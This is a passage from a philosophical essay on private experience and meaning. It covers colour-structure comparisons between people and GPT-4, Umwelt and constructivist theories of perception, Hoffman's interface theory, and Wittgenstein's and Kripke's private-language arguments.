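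Σ<sub>i,j,k,l</sub> (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² G<sub>ik</sub> G<sub>jl</sub>

Pairing i with k and j with l adds little to the sum if i and j are about as different as k and l, and a lot if they aren't. Suppose two people both have the square with yellow and green 0.8 apart, and each colour has a weight of 1/4. Pairing every colour with itself gives a sum of 0. Swapping red and green gives 0.01, because four terms involve distances of 1 and 0.8, and each adds 0.04 × 1/16. But swapping yellow with green and red with blue also gives 0, so the method can't distinguish this swap from the right pairing. It can recover the right pairing reliably only if the colours have no undetectable swaps.

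Kawakita and colleagues collected ratings of 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, most of them probably with red-green deficiencies. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which was too few to work out one person's structure, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared one group with another. They made 20 such comparisons of each kind. For each comparison, they ran the search 200 times and kept the result with the lowest sum, because a single run can get stuck on a poor solution. They restored the labels only after the search, then counted how many colours were paired with themselves.

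| Groups compared | Right colour is the best match | Right colour is in the best three | Right colour is in the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The match between typical groups is also evidence against undetectable swaps. If one of Palmer's reversals preserved the dissimilarities among these colours, the reversed pairing would have fitted as well as the correct one, and the method should often have chosen it.

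The result for colour-blind people shows why labels matter. In one comparison, the ratings of a typical and a colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66, which would normally suggest that they saw colours in fairly similar ways. But reddish and greenish colours look similar to the colour-blind group and very different to the typical group, and this was probably enough to prevent a match. The sky may still look much the same to both groups, so the failed match doesn't show that every colour looks different to them.

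The study didn't compare any one person's red with another's. An average of 128 people could hide a few with unusual colour experiences, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 judgments from each person. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) reports that Naotsugu Tsuchiya, another member of the team, has since described "intermediate forms" of colour vision between the typical and atypical groups.

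The ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look to them. Evidence from children makes it less likely that this knowledge fully explains the ratings. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues in which children aged three to twelve had a colour similarity structure close to that of adults. According to Infobae, Tsuchiya told New Scientist that sensory experience has similar patterns across cultures despite their different colour names, which he takes to mean that language does little to change immediate perception. But even three-year-olds usually know some colour words, so the studies don't completely separate colour experience from language.

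### A language model with a human colour structure

The same method gave a more awkward result when the team applied it to language models, programs trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate pairs of the same 93 colours from 0 to 7. The models received only hex codes, strings of characters that specify how much red, green and blue to mix on a screen, and no pictures.

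When the researchers compared GPT-4's ratings with the average ratings of people with typical colour vision, the method paired 85 of the 93 colours correctly. It paired only 11 correctly for GPT-3.5. Two standard ways of calculating colour differences did worse still, with five correct pairs for RGB and four for LAB, so GPT-4 can't simply have been using one of those calculations. Its 91% success rate can't be fairly compared with the 51% between groups of people, because the human averages used to test GPT-4 drew on all the participants and so contained less noise.

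GPT-4 is weak evidence that a program can learn the structure of human colour experience from words alone, because its training may have included images. GPT-3.5 is a better test of learning from text, and it recovered the structure only roughly. But blind people can learn a good deal about colour relations from conversation, so it wouldn't be surprising if a text-trained model could too.

Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for matching experience. If it were sufficient, GPT-4 would see red much as the average participant does, a conclusion they reject. The philosopher Keith Allen agrees, saying in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a model's match with human judgments doesn't show that it has conscious colour experiences.

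A structuralist can accept this and still argue that structure may determine what experiences are like, even if it doesn't determine whether something has them. A counterexample would need two conscious beings with the same structure but different experiences. GPT-4 isn't a counterexample unless there is independent reason to think that it is conscious and sees colours differently from us.

### Is there anything left to compare?

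Some structuralists think two minds can't have different experiences if all the relations among those experiences are the same. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that such a difference is not logically possible because nobody can coherently specify it. The difference would certainly be hard to describe. If a friend tells you that her red isn't like yours, you may ask whether it is darker, warmer or closer to orange, but these are all questions about relations. If every answer is the same for both of you, a structuralist will say that nothing is left to compare. The logical positivists, including Schlick, went further and called the inverted spectrum meaningless because no observation could confirm or refute it.

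The positivists' conclusion is too strong. Suppose a woman wakes up to find that tomatoes look the way grass looked yesterday, and grass looks the way tomatoes did. She would notice at once, and her account of the change would make sense. If her neighbour's experiences stayed the same overnight, the two women must have seen colours differently from each other either before or after the change. So it can be meaningful to say that two people see colours differently.

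A structuralist can answer that the woman notices the change only by comparing what she sees with what she remembers, and that this comparison is one more relation. Now suppose that over the years her memories change to match what she sees, as Dennett thought a coffee taster's might, until tomatoes seem to look as they always did. A structuralist has to say that her old experience of tomatoes has returned, while Locke's defenders will say that she still has the experience grass used to give her and has forgotten the difference. The defenders' story seems intelligible, but that is weak evidence that it is possible. Neither side has an observation that would decide between them.

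Structuralists can also argue that researchers have compared too few relations. In *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), Robert Van Gulick replied to Palmer that colour experience depends on relations outside the colour space as well as inside it. Red may be related to warmth, ripeness and alarm as well as to orange and pink. Kawakita and colleagues similarly propose comparing colours with sounds and other sensations, reasoning that the more relations an experience has, the more precisely they identify it. A model that matched people on 93 colours might fail this wider test. But wider comparisons would only add relations, and a sceptic could ask the same question about the larger structure.

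Strict structuralism also has the odd consequence that hardly anyone ever has the same colour experience as anyone else. Holger Lyre, a philosopher at the University of Magdeburg, says in Infobae's report that each experience depends on all the others. If so, as Allen points out, a difference at one point changes relations throughout the structure. A man who confuses red and green would then see even a blue sky differently from his sister, because his blue is related differently to his other colours. Since no two people are likely to agree on every shade, the same would be true of almost any two people. Structuralists would do better to say that experiences are alike to the degree that their relations are alike.

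### Looking for the difference in the brain

Locke attributed his swap to a difference in the structure of the two men's organs, and scientists can look for such differences. In September 2025, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels of the University of Tübingen published a study that used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers could already work out which colour a person was seeing from earlier scans of the same brain. Bannert and Bartels instead predicted the colour by comparing a person's scan with other people's scans, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*. They concluded that brains represent colour far more uniformly than scientists had thought.

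If Locke's two men lay in the scanner, one might expect a violet to produce in the first man the brain pattern that a marigold produces in the second. The Tübingen result makes widespread swaps of this kind less likely, at least in the brain areas the team studied. But Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way?* notes that only 15 people took part, all with normal colour vision, and that they saw three colours at two brightness levels. A rare person with inverted colours could easily be absent from such a small group. Functional MRI also measures activity across millimetres of tissue, so it may miss finer differences in how nerve cells respond.

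According to Infobae, Brian Wandell of Stanford University showed that activity in the visual cortex reflects the pattern of similarities that people report. This makes it less likely that their ratings are merely a habit of speech, but the finding still concerns how experiences relate to one another.

Bartels told Science News that the Tübingen findings can't show how it feels to see red (*Your red is my red, at least to our brains*). But they strengthen the argument from analogy. If violets cause similar activity in two brains, and experience depends on that activity, the violets probably look similar to both people. The scans can't test the assumption that similar activity comes with similar experience. Hirstein's imagined surgery might offer a more direct test if it let one person have another's perceptions unchanged.

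## Does each mind construct the world it lives in?

Locke assumed that his two men were looking at the same violet, even if it looked different to each of them. But if each mind constructs the world it perceives, as the constructed world thesis holds, the two men might not share even the flower. There is a good case that perception involves a lot of construction, but it doesn't follow that the results are private, since people have similar bodies and correct their mistakes against the same surroundings.

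### The tick and the soap bubble

In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) asked readers to picture a flowering meadow with a soap bubble around each creature, containing only what that creature perceives. Anyone who stepped into the bubble of a field mouse or a butterfly would find many of the meadow's colours gone and what remained related in new ways. Von Uexküll called this perceived world an Umwelt, the German word for environment.

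His most famous example is the female tick, which is blind and deaf. After mating, she climbs a twig, guided by her light-sensitive skin, and waits for a mammal. According to Klinke's *Arguing With Jakob von Uexküll's Umwelten* (2023), the wait can last up to eighteen years. From then on, she responds to only three cues. The smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, makes her drop. If she lands on something warm, she feels for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. Otherwise she has missed, and she climbs up again. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid at the right temperature, not only blood.

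Each action also determines what the tick senses next. The smell makes her fall, and she lands on something warm or cold, which determines what she does next. Von Uexküll therefore held that an animal's perceptions and actions together form "a closed unit".

As Feiten explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (2022), von Uexküll used the word Umwelt in two ways. Sometimes it means the set of features that an animal can detect and respond to, which a biologist can map from outside by experiment. At other times it means the world as the animal lives through it, which the biologist can only imagine. In the newer translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), von Uexküll compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. He adds that he isn't asking how butyric acid smells to her, which a complete map of her Umwelt in the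 first sense would leave out.

In the first sense, an Umwelt is a selection from surroundings that other creatures can share. The biologist, for example, can also smell butyric acid. In the second sense, von Uexküll thought the subject constructs its world. He adapted this view from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind itself supplies the space in which things appear to it. Von Uexküll gave the view a bodily basis by tracing our experience of three dimensions to the three semicircular canals of the inner ear. He denied that all living things share a single space and, as Feiten reports, believed that each human being also has a private Umwelt that nobody else can enter.

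This conclusion fits poorly with his own research. Von Uexküll described the tick's Umwelt as a piece cut out of its surroundings, and said that those surroundings are simply our human Umwelt. Ticks, twigs and mammals therefore all belong to the biologist's world. A colleague can also repeat the membrane experiment and get the same result. If each biologist lived in a sealed world, it would be hard to explain what they were agreeing about.

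### Von Glasersfeld's key

Ernst von Glasersfeld (1917–2010), a philosopher and psychologist, extended the idea of construction to all knowledge, including science, in a view he called radical constructivism. He argued that nobody can check whether a belief matches reality, because that would require comparing the belief with reality as it is apart from anyone's perceptions and beliefs. He proposed that a belief need not match reality to count as knowledge, as people usually think it must. It need only be viable, meaning that it works for our purposes and survives the obstacles we meet.

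He compared knowledge to a key. Burglars can open the same lock with keys of quite different shapes, so when a key works, we learn what it can do but not what the lock looks like inside. He didn't deny that a world exists outside the mind. In his account, we run into it when our constructions fail, as when a key jams, but then we learn only that this key is wrong.

Critics reply that radical constructivism refutes itself. If von Glasersfeld claims that it correctly describes how people come to know things, he is claiming knowledge that matches reality after all. If he doesn't claim this, the critics see no reason to accept it. Von Glasersfeld agreed that he would contradict himself if he called his theory true. He offered it as a way of thinking that people could try out and judge by its usefulness. Many teachers have found it useful because it reminds them that pupils have to build their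 own understanding and can't simply receive the teacher's.

This answer removes the contradiction but weakens his case against realists, who think that we can know what the world is like. A physics teacher who believes that her lessons describe real atoms also has a viable way of thinking, so von Glasersfeld can offer her an alternative but can't say that she is wrong. His point about checking also proves less than it may seem to, because a belief could match the world even if we can't check that it does. A woman who has never seen the inside of her front-door lock may still have a key that matches it exactly.

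Viability can even be evidence of a match. Far fewer keys will open a hundred different locks than will open one. A commuter's belief that there is a bridge at the end of her street has to fit her walk to work, the bus timetable, the map and the directions her neighbour gives to visitors. It is hard to see how the belief could fit all of these if there were no bridge.

### A life in a submarine

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based a similar view on how the nervous system works. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), they described it as operationally closed, meaning that activity in the network of nerve cells always leads to further activity in the same network. Something outside can trigger a change, but the network's structure determines what the change will be. For example, the same knock at the door can make a dog bark and a cat hide because their nervous systems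 are structured differently.

Maturana and Varela imagined a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. An observer on the shore radios to congratulate him on avoiding the reefs. The man is puzzled, since he knows nothing about reefs and has only been working levers and keeping his dials in the right relation to one another. They thought an organism is in the same position, and that only an observer who can see both the organism and its surroundings can say that it avoids or represents anything in them.

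Maturana and Varela also cited an experiment on frogs. If an experimenter turns a tadpole's eye upside down and later covers the other eye, the adult frog shoots out its tongue in exactly the wrong direction and never learns to correct its aim. They took this to show that the frog's nervous system just links a place on the retina to a movement of the tongue, and that the frog doesn't aim at a fly in an outside world.

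An operationally closed system is still constantly disturbed from outside, unlike Leibniz's monads, which no other created thing can affect. Over a long history of such disturbances, an organism and its surroundings come to fit each other. Maturana and Varela called this structural coupling, and two organisms can be coupled in the same way. The submarine's dials would have given different readings if the reefs had been somewhere else, so what the man does depends on where the reefs are, even though he has no idea they exist.

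### Perception as a corrected guess

Many neuroscientists now think of perception as a kind of inference, an idea that goes back to Helmholtz. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* why vision seems to need inference. The image on the retina is flat, and many three-dimensional scenes could have produced it, so the visual system has to rely on assumptions. For example, it seems to assume that light usually comes from above.

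According to predictive processing, a family of theories built on this idea, the brain is always guessing what its senses will register next. It compares each guess with the incoming signal and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to revise the guess. What we perceive is the brain's current best guess.

How far an error changes the guess depends on precision, the inverse of the variance. Suppose a walker expects a gate to be 20 metres away, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, while the signal from her eyes suggests 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 2. The precisions are 1/16 for her expectation and 1/4 for the signal. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is their average weighted by precision:

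(20 × 1/16 + 30 × 1/4) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = 28 metres

The brain has corrected its guess by 80% of the 10-metre error. At dusk, when her eyes are less reliable, the signal might have a standard deviation of 8 metres and a precision of 1/64. The correction then falls to 20%, so the same signal of 30 metres from the same gate leads to an estimate of 22 metres.

A strong expectation can override the sensory signal almost completely. When people look at the inside of a hollow mask, they usually see a normal face bulging towards them, because they have seen many faces and nearly all bulged outwards.

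Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain works like this, and philosophers disagree about what it would mean. Jakob Hohwy thinks that the brain has access only to its sensory signals and has to infer everything beyond them. Andy Clark answers that predictions guide action, and that acting keeps us in contact with the world. On either view, the world still constrains the walker's guess. If she reaches for the latch too early, she will feel nothing there, and her brain will have another error to correct.

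### Does fitness beat truth?

The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman believes that evolution has, in a way, built our senses to mislead us. If so, correcting errors would be little help. In his interface theory of perception, space, time and physical objects are like icons on a computer screen. A blue folder helps you find a file, but nothing inside the computer is blue or folder-shaped. Von Uexküll rejected Darwin's theory of natural selection, as Klinke recounts, but Hoffman uses it to reach a rather similar picture.

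The mathematical part of his case is the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which he proved with the mathematician Chetan Prakash and others. It compares two creatures that have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is and how much it would benefit them. The Truth creature works out which state most probably caused each sensory signal, then chooses the signal whose most probable cause would benefit it more. The Fitness-only creature works out the average benefit of choosing each signal across all the signal's possible causes.

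Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals:

| Food | How common it is | Benefit | Chance of signal A | Chance of signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Signal A most likely comes from food 2 and signal B from food 3, so the Truth creature chooses A. Given signal A, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so choosing A gives an average benefit of 5. Given signal B, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the one-in-five chance of the excellent food 1 raises the average benefit to 6.6. The Fitness-only creature therefore chooses B. In competition, the Fitness-only population would be expected to drive the Truth population to extinction.

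The theorem generalises this result. If a creature can have |X| different percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1). This minimum is one in three with four percepts and 98% with 101. The probability is taken over all possible ways of assigning benefits and frequencies to the states of the world, with no assumed connection between benefits and frequencies.

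But the Truth creature is a poor representative of accurate perception, because it discards everything it knows except the most likely cause. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain may well take an umbrella without giving up on truth. The Fitness-only creature uses the same probabilities about the same foods, and uses more of them. The theorem therefore gives a good reason not to act on a single best guess, but not a reason to think that perception hides the world. Prakash and colleagues also conclude that perception isn't inference about an objective world at all, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

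Hoffman's group also simulated creatures with only a few percepts. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs their argument with bananas, which are best when yellow and worse when green or black. An animal with four percepts does best if it sees slightly underripe and slightly overripe bananas as the same, because they are equally nutritious. In his model, this scheme scores 0.67 on average, compared with 0.48 for the best scheme that keeps the bananas in order of ripeness.

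Martínez objects that this works only for an animal that decides from a single cue. Suppose you are buying bananas and don't yet know whether they are for tonight or for Friday. Seeing only how good each banana is wouldn't help, because that depends on when you will eat it, which your eyes can't detect. It would be more useful to see how ripe each one is and then decide. Martínez argues that most animals are in this position, because they have to combine information from several senses and from memory.

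Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) made a related point with their own simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose food lives in fresh water. If the frog sees very fresh and very salty pools as the same, because both would kill its eggs, it will have trouble finding food.

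In their simulations, each creature had a scheme for seeing eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green. A scheme counted as accurate if one colour covered the smaller amounts and the other the larger, which is true of only about 1% of possible schemes. The creatures made choices, reproduced according to their success and passed on their schemes with occasional mutations. After 1,500 generations with a single task, an accurate scheme was the most common one in 8% of simulations. This rose to more than half with 200 tasks and 97% with 2,000. Two tasks could be enough if they were different. When their payoffs overlapped by about half, accurate schemes won 91% of the time.

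Prakash and colleagues had already considered changing benefits. They replied that the theorem still applies at each moment, since both creatures then face the same benefits. This reply works only if a creature's perception can change along with its goals. Berke and colleagues assume that it can't, and point out that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals can affect perception. Berke and colleagues also set a low standard of accuracy, since a creature that sees only "less" and "more" is far from seeing the world as it is.

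Dalla Riva, in the preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He proves that when one way of perceiving has to serve many tasks, and there are enough percepts, the best way distinguishes any two states of the world whose difference matters to some task. States whose difference never matters can look the same without hurting performance on any task. On this account, Hoffman is right about the distinctions a species has never needed, and Berke and colleagues are right about those it has needed. People need many distinctions, so their perception probably gets much right, but it isn't guaranteed to cover everything.

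The interface theory also faces a version of the self-refutation objection. One critic worried that if the theory is true, we can never know it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman's group answer that no scientific theory can be proved true. That is correct, but the difficulty remains. They treat even nerve cells as icons, so the fossils, genes and offspring that are our evidence that human senses evolved by natural selection would presumably be icons too. If we can learn nothing from the icons about what lies behind them, the theory loses much of the support for its starting point.

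### From constructed to private

Even if every mind constructs its world, it doesn't follow that this world is private. What I construct can be just like what you construct, as when two proofreaders each fill in the same missing letter. So the fact that I constructed my world doesn't mean that only I can know it.

There are good reasons to expect people to construct similar worlds. According to Feiten, von Uexküll himself thought that a creature's species largely determines the structure of its world. Human beings share the same type of eye and inner ear, and a need for food and company. They also make many of the same mistakes. For example, most museum visitors will see a hollow mask bulge outwards.

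Different surroundings may lead people to construct different worlds. In a study published in 1966, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits found that the Müller-Lyer illusion was much stronger for people in Evanston, Illinois, than for people in several African societies. They suggested that growing up among rectangular buildings strengthens the illusion, though other researchers have disputed this explanation. Training also changes what people perceive, so a mechanic hears a loose belt where her passenger hears only a noisy engine. But these differences don't make anyone's world private, because researchers could measure the illusion in all these groups, and the mechanic can show her passenger the belt and explain what to listen for.

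People also correct their constructions against their shared surroundings. Two guests coming downstairs in the dark may both expect one more step than there is, and both will discover the mistake when their feet hit the floor. The frog with the rotated eye shows what can happen when this correction fails, but people are more flexible. In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down. At first he reached in the wrong direction, but within about a week he could move around and handle things fairly well. His brain had built a new link between sight and touch, which the chairs and doorways he kept bumping into had helped to shape.

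Correction doesn't force everyone to build exactly the same thing, because more than one construction can work. Dalla Riva's result determines which states of the world a creature should tell apart, but not which percept it should use for each. One frog might have the percept for fresh water that another has for salt water, and both would still choose the right pools. This is Locke's swap again, though human colours leave less room for such a swap. Two people could differ in this way and still live in the same world.

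## Can a word have a meaning that only one mind could know?

People who live in the same world might still mean different things by the same words. According to the private meaning thesis, they might never find out, because what each person means depends on things only that person can know. The thesis seems wrong for most shared words, since other people and the things around us help determine what those words mean. It is harder to say whether someone could name a sensation with a sign that nobody else could ever understand. Wittgenstein's argument that this is impossible is one of the best known in twentieth-century philosophy, and philosophers still disagree about whether it works.

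### Locke's gold and Russell's chalk

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, observed that a man's thoughts are "within his own breast, invisible and hidden from others", and that he makes them known through words, which are their outward marks. Locke concluded that words "in their primary or immediate signification" stand only for ideas in the speaker's own mind, because a speaker chooses what his words signify and cannot make a word the sign of something he has no idea of.

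His example is gold. A child who has noticed only the metal's shining yellow uses "gold" for that colour, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who has also noticed the metal's weight uses the word to mean something yellow and heavy, and others also include in its meaning that it melts or that a smith can hammer it into shape.

Locke knew that speakers also suppose their words stand for the ideas in their hearers' minds and for things as they really are, although he thought the second supposition brought only obscurity and confusion. He also held that a speaker is intelligible only if his words excite the same ideas in his hearer. By this standard, the two men who see violets and marigolds differently would never speak intelligibly to each other about the colour of a flower, even though they could run a flower shop together for years without a misunderstanding. That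 seems wrong, and it suggests that something other than matching ideas makes their talk intelligible.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took the idea further in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* (1918). He held that we can understand the simplest words only through acquaintance, or direct awareness of the objects they stand for. Someone who has never seen red can't learn what "red" means from a dictionary. Russell said that a logically perfect language would have a separate word for every simple object, and that its vocabulary "would be very largely private to one speaker". By a simple object he meant something like the white patch you see when you look at a piece of chalk, rather than the chalk itself. If only you are acquainted with that patch, nobody else can understand your name for it.

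Russell thought this language would be hopelessly inconvenient for daily life. He said it would be "absolutely fatal" if people meant the same things by their words, since they are acquainted with different things. A Londoner who talks about Piccadilly abroad means something that his hearers can't, because they know it only as an important street in London. But if one of them later asks a taxi driver to take her to Piccadilly, she will arrive at the street the Londoner was talking about. They have different conceptions of the same street, and he could tell her most of what his contains.

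### Frege's hundred-mark notes

The German logician Gottlob Frege objected in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918) to any account that makes meanings private. He used "idea" for sensations, mental images and feelings, and he agreed that each idea belongs to one person. But he argued that what a sentence expresses, which he called a thought, can't be an idea. If it were, there would be no Pythagorean theorem, only my Pythagorean theorem and yours. Each mathematician's science would consist of the contents of his own mind, and no two mathematicians could contradict each other. They would be like two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket.

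Frege concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", separate from both physical things and ideas. He then had to explain how a mind can grasp a thought. Near the end of the essay, he wrote that without something non-sensible, "everyone would remain shut up in his inner world". *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (2015) argues that, in Frege's view, language lets us grasp thoughts, while ideas only accompany them.

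Locke has a reply that doesn't need a third realm. Two mathematicians can contradict each other if their ideas are of the same kind, as two readers can argue about a novel when each owns a copy. This meets Frege's objection, but it makes a word's meaning a kind of idea that many minds can have. Only whether two people's ideas are of the same kind remains private. Wittgenstein questioned whether a mind could settle even what kind of thing its word stood for on its own.

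### The sensation diary

Wittgenstein probably had Russell's lecture in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*. In section 243 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he defined a private language as one whose words refer to "what only the speaker can know", the speaker's immediate private sensations, so that nobody else can understand it. A secret code doesn't count, because other people can work it out, as later readers did with the shorthand in Samuel Pepys's diary.

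He also did not mean our ordinary talk about sensations. In section 244, he suggested how a child might learn the word "pain". The child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and, later, sentences. He learns the word as a replacement for crying, which other people can hear.

Section 258 describes a man who has no such help. He wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation, so he writes "S" in a calendar on each day he has it. He can't define S in words, because other people could then understand it. Instead he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly. This is supposed to ensure that he remembers the connection between sign and sensation correctly, but Wittgenstein objected that he has "no criterion of correctness". Whatever seems right to him will be right, which Wittgenstein took to mean that we can't talk about "right" here.

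The difficulty goes back to earlier remarks in the book about pointing. Suppose a teacher points to two nuts and says "two". A pupil might think she is naming the nuts or their colour unless he already knows that she means a number. Similarly, the diarist's S could stand for a throb, for a throb on the left side, or for the gloom that comes with it. If he feels a stronger throb on the right on Tuesday, concentrating harder on Monday would not have settled whether that is S too. Wittgenstein added in section 261 that the diarist can't even assume S names a sensation, because "sensation" is a word of our common language.

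The diarist may reply that he remembers what he meant. In section 265, Wittgenstein compared this to looking up a word in a dictionary that exists only in the imagination. A traveller can check her memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable, but this helps only because her picture might match a real timetable. If the diarist has nothing beyond his memory, he can only check it against itself, which Wittgenstein compared to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

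In section 270, Wittgenstein lets the diarist discover a use for his sign. Whenever he writes S, a manometer, a device for measuring pressure, shows that his blood pressure has risen, so he can report a rise without looking at the device. But it no longer matters whether he has the same sensation each time, as long as his blood pressure goes up. Other people can learn what S means too, since it now means something like "the feeling I get when my blood pressure rises".

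Finally, section 293 describes people who each have a box containing something they call a beetle. Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, it isn't the name of the thing in the box, because the thing could change or disappear without affecting how anyone uses the word.

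Wittgenstein used the beetle to criticize the idea that "pain" is a label each of us sticks on an inner object. Some readers have taken it to show that there are no pains, or that they don't matter. He rejected this in section 304, where he agreed that no difference could be greater than that between someone who is in pain and someone who only behaves as if he were. His argument is compatible with Locke's story about the violets, since two florists with different experiences can still use "blue" in the same way.

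### Could a solitary speaker be right or wrong?

Every reading of these remarks is controversial, and some commentators doubt that they contain a single argument. In *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Garrett reconstructs the diary passage in three steps.

1. Any possible language must allow a difference between being right and seeming right.
2. A private language allows no such difference.
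3. So there can't be a private language.

For a long time, many philosophers thought the second step rested on doubts about memory. On this reading, the diarist might misremember Monday's sensation and could never check. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that public words have the same problem. Even if the diarist could ask a friend, he would still have to recognise the friend's words and remember what they meant. Ayer argued that every check has to end with something a person just recognises, and he saw no reason why that couldn't be a sensation. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe left on his island as an infant who grows up to invent names for the birds around him. Ayer thought that if Crusoe could name birds, he could also name his feelings.

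The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the reading that Ayer's objection depends on. Anthony Kenny had pointed out that the diarist must remember what S means, which is different from never misapplying it. The encyclopedia goes further and places the problem on Monday, before there is anything to remember. If the diarist named a sensation then, an ordinary, fallible memory would be good enough, but if he didn't, no later memory can give S a meaning. When he writes S on Tuesday, he may mean his current sensation, but then "this is S" can't be false, so he learns nothing from it. Or he may mean the sensation he named on Monday, but this assumes that the naming worked.

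This version avoids Ayer's objection about memory and allows for his Crusoe, who lives among real birds and can be right or wrong about them. The encyclopedia explains how language might still be essentially social by comparing it to chess, which is essentially a game for two even though a person can play against himself.

The claim that attention can't pick out a kind of sensation is less convincing. Human beings treat some things as alike before they have any words, as a baby does when she burns her hand once and pulls away from the next hot thing. Perhaps the diarist's nervous system groups his throbs in the same way, and this settles what counts as another S. But then he can be right or wrong about something beyond his impressions, and a scientist might discover it. His sign would have a meaning, but one that other people could understand.

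Crispin Wright, whose suggestion Garrett takes up, thought Wittgenstein had underestimated what the diarist could do alone. Suppose the diarist names three sensations, S, T and U, and finds that they always come in that order. If he writes U, T, U one day, he can conclude that the first entry was probably a mistake and should have been S. He has then found a difference between what seemed right and what was right, without anyone else correcting him.

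This seems to me a better defence than an appeal to memory, although the pattern doesn't prove which entry was wrong.

Scientists have the same trouble with a single odd reading. But the diarist could tell a friend about the pattern, and if the friend had three sensations in the same fixed order, he would have begun to learn the diarist's language. The diarist's signs become less private the more a pattern helps to settle what they mean.

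Garrett prefers a different argument, from the philosopher John Cook. A son who has his father's build doesn't have a second build that merely resembles it. If headaches are like builds, two people can have the same headache, so a private language has nothing unshareable to describe. This works against the claim that nobody can have another person's sensation, but Wittgenstein defined a private language by what only the speaker can know. Two people might have the same headache without either being able to know it.

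### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), found a more general problem in the same book. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without claiming that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

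x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so you should have answered 5. Your past answers don't refute him, because they fit both meanings. For example, 12 plus 30 and 12 quus 30 are both 42. The sceptic wants to know what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

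The sceptic argues that even if you learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result, by "count" you may have meant "quount". Quounting is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic also rejects the reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, because someone who tends to forget to carry the one is disposed to answer 115, and we don't conclude that 115 is the correct answer to the sum he meant. Our dispositions also don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, while addition has an answer for all of them. A mental image or a feeling of understanding seems even less able to contain infinitely many answers.

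Kripke concluded that no fact about a person considered in isolation makes it true that she means addition by "plus". His solution was to ask when we are entitled to say that she does. A teacher says that a pupil means addition once the pupil's answers agree with other people's often enough. There is no such test for someone considered in isolation, so whatever seems right to her is right, and a private language is impossible.

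Simon Blackburn defended the solitary speaker in 1984. If one person's dispositions can't make 125 the correct answer, he argued, it is hard to see how many people's dispositions could. A community has also done only finitely many sums, and the sceptic can ask whether its members all meant quus. Communities can also be wrong, since 68 + 57 would still be 125 if everyone forgot to carry the one.

Kripke's version is also doubtful as a reading of Wittgenstein, who stated the paradox in section 201 and immediately called it a misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kripke's reading would make the sensation diary superfluous, since the need for a community would already have ruled out private languages. Kripke's problem is serious for every theory of meaning, so it gives little support to the view that public words have meanings and private signs don't.

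### Meaning outside the head

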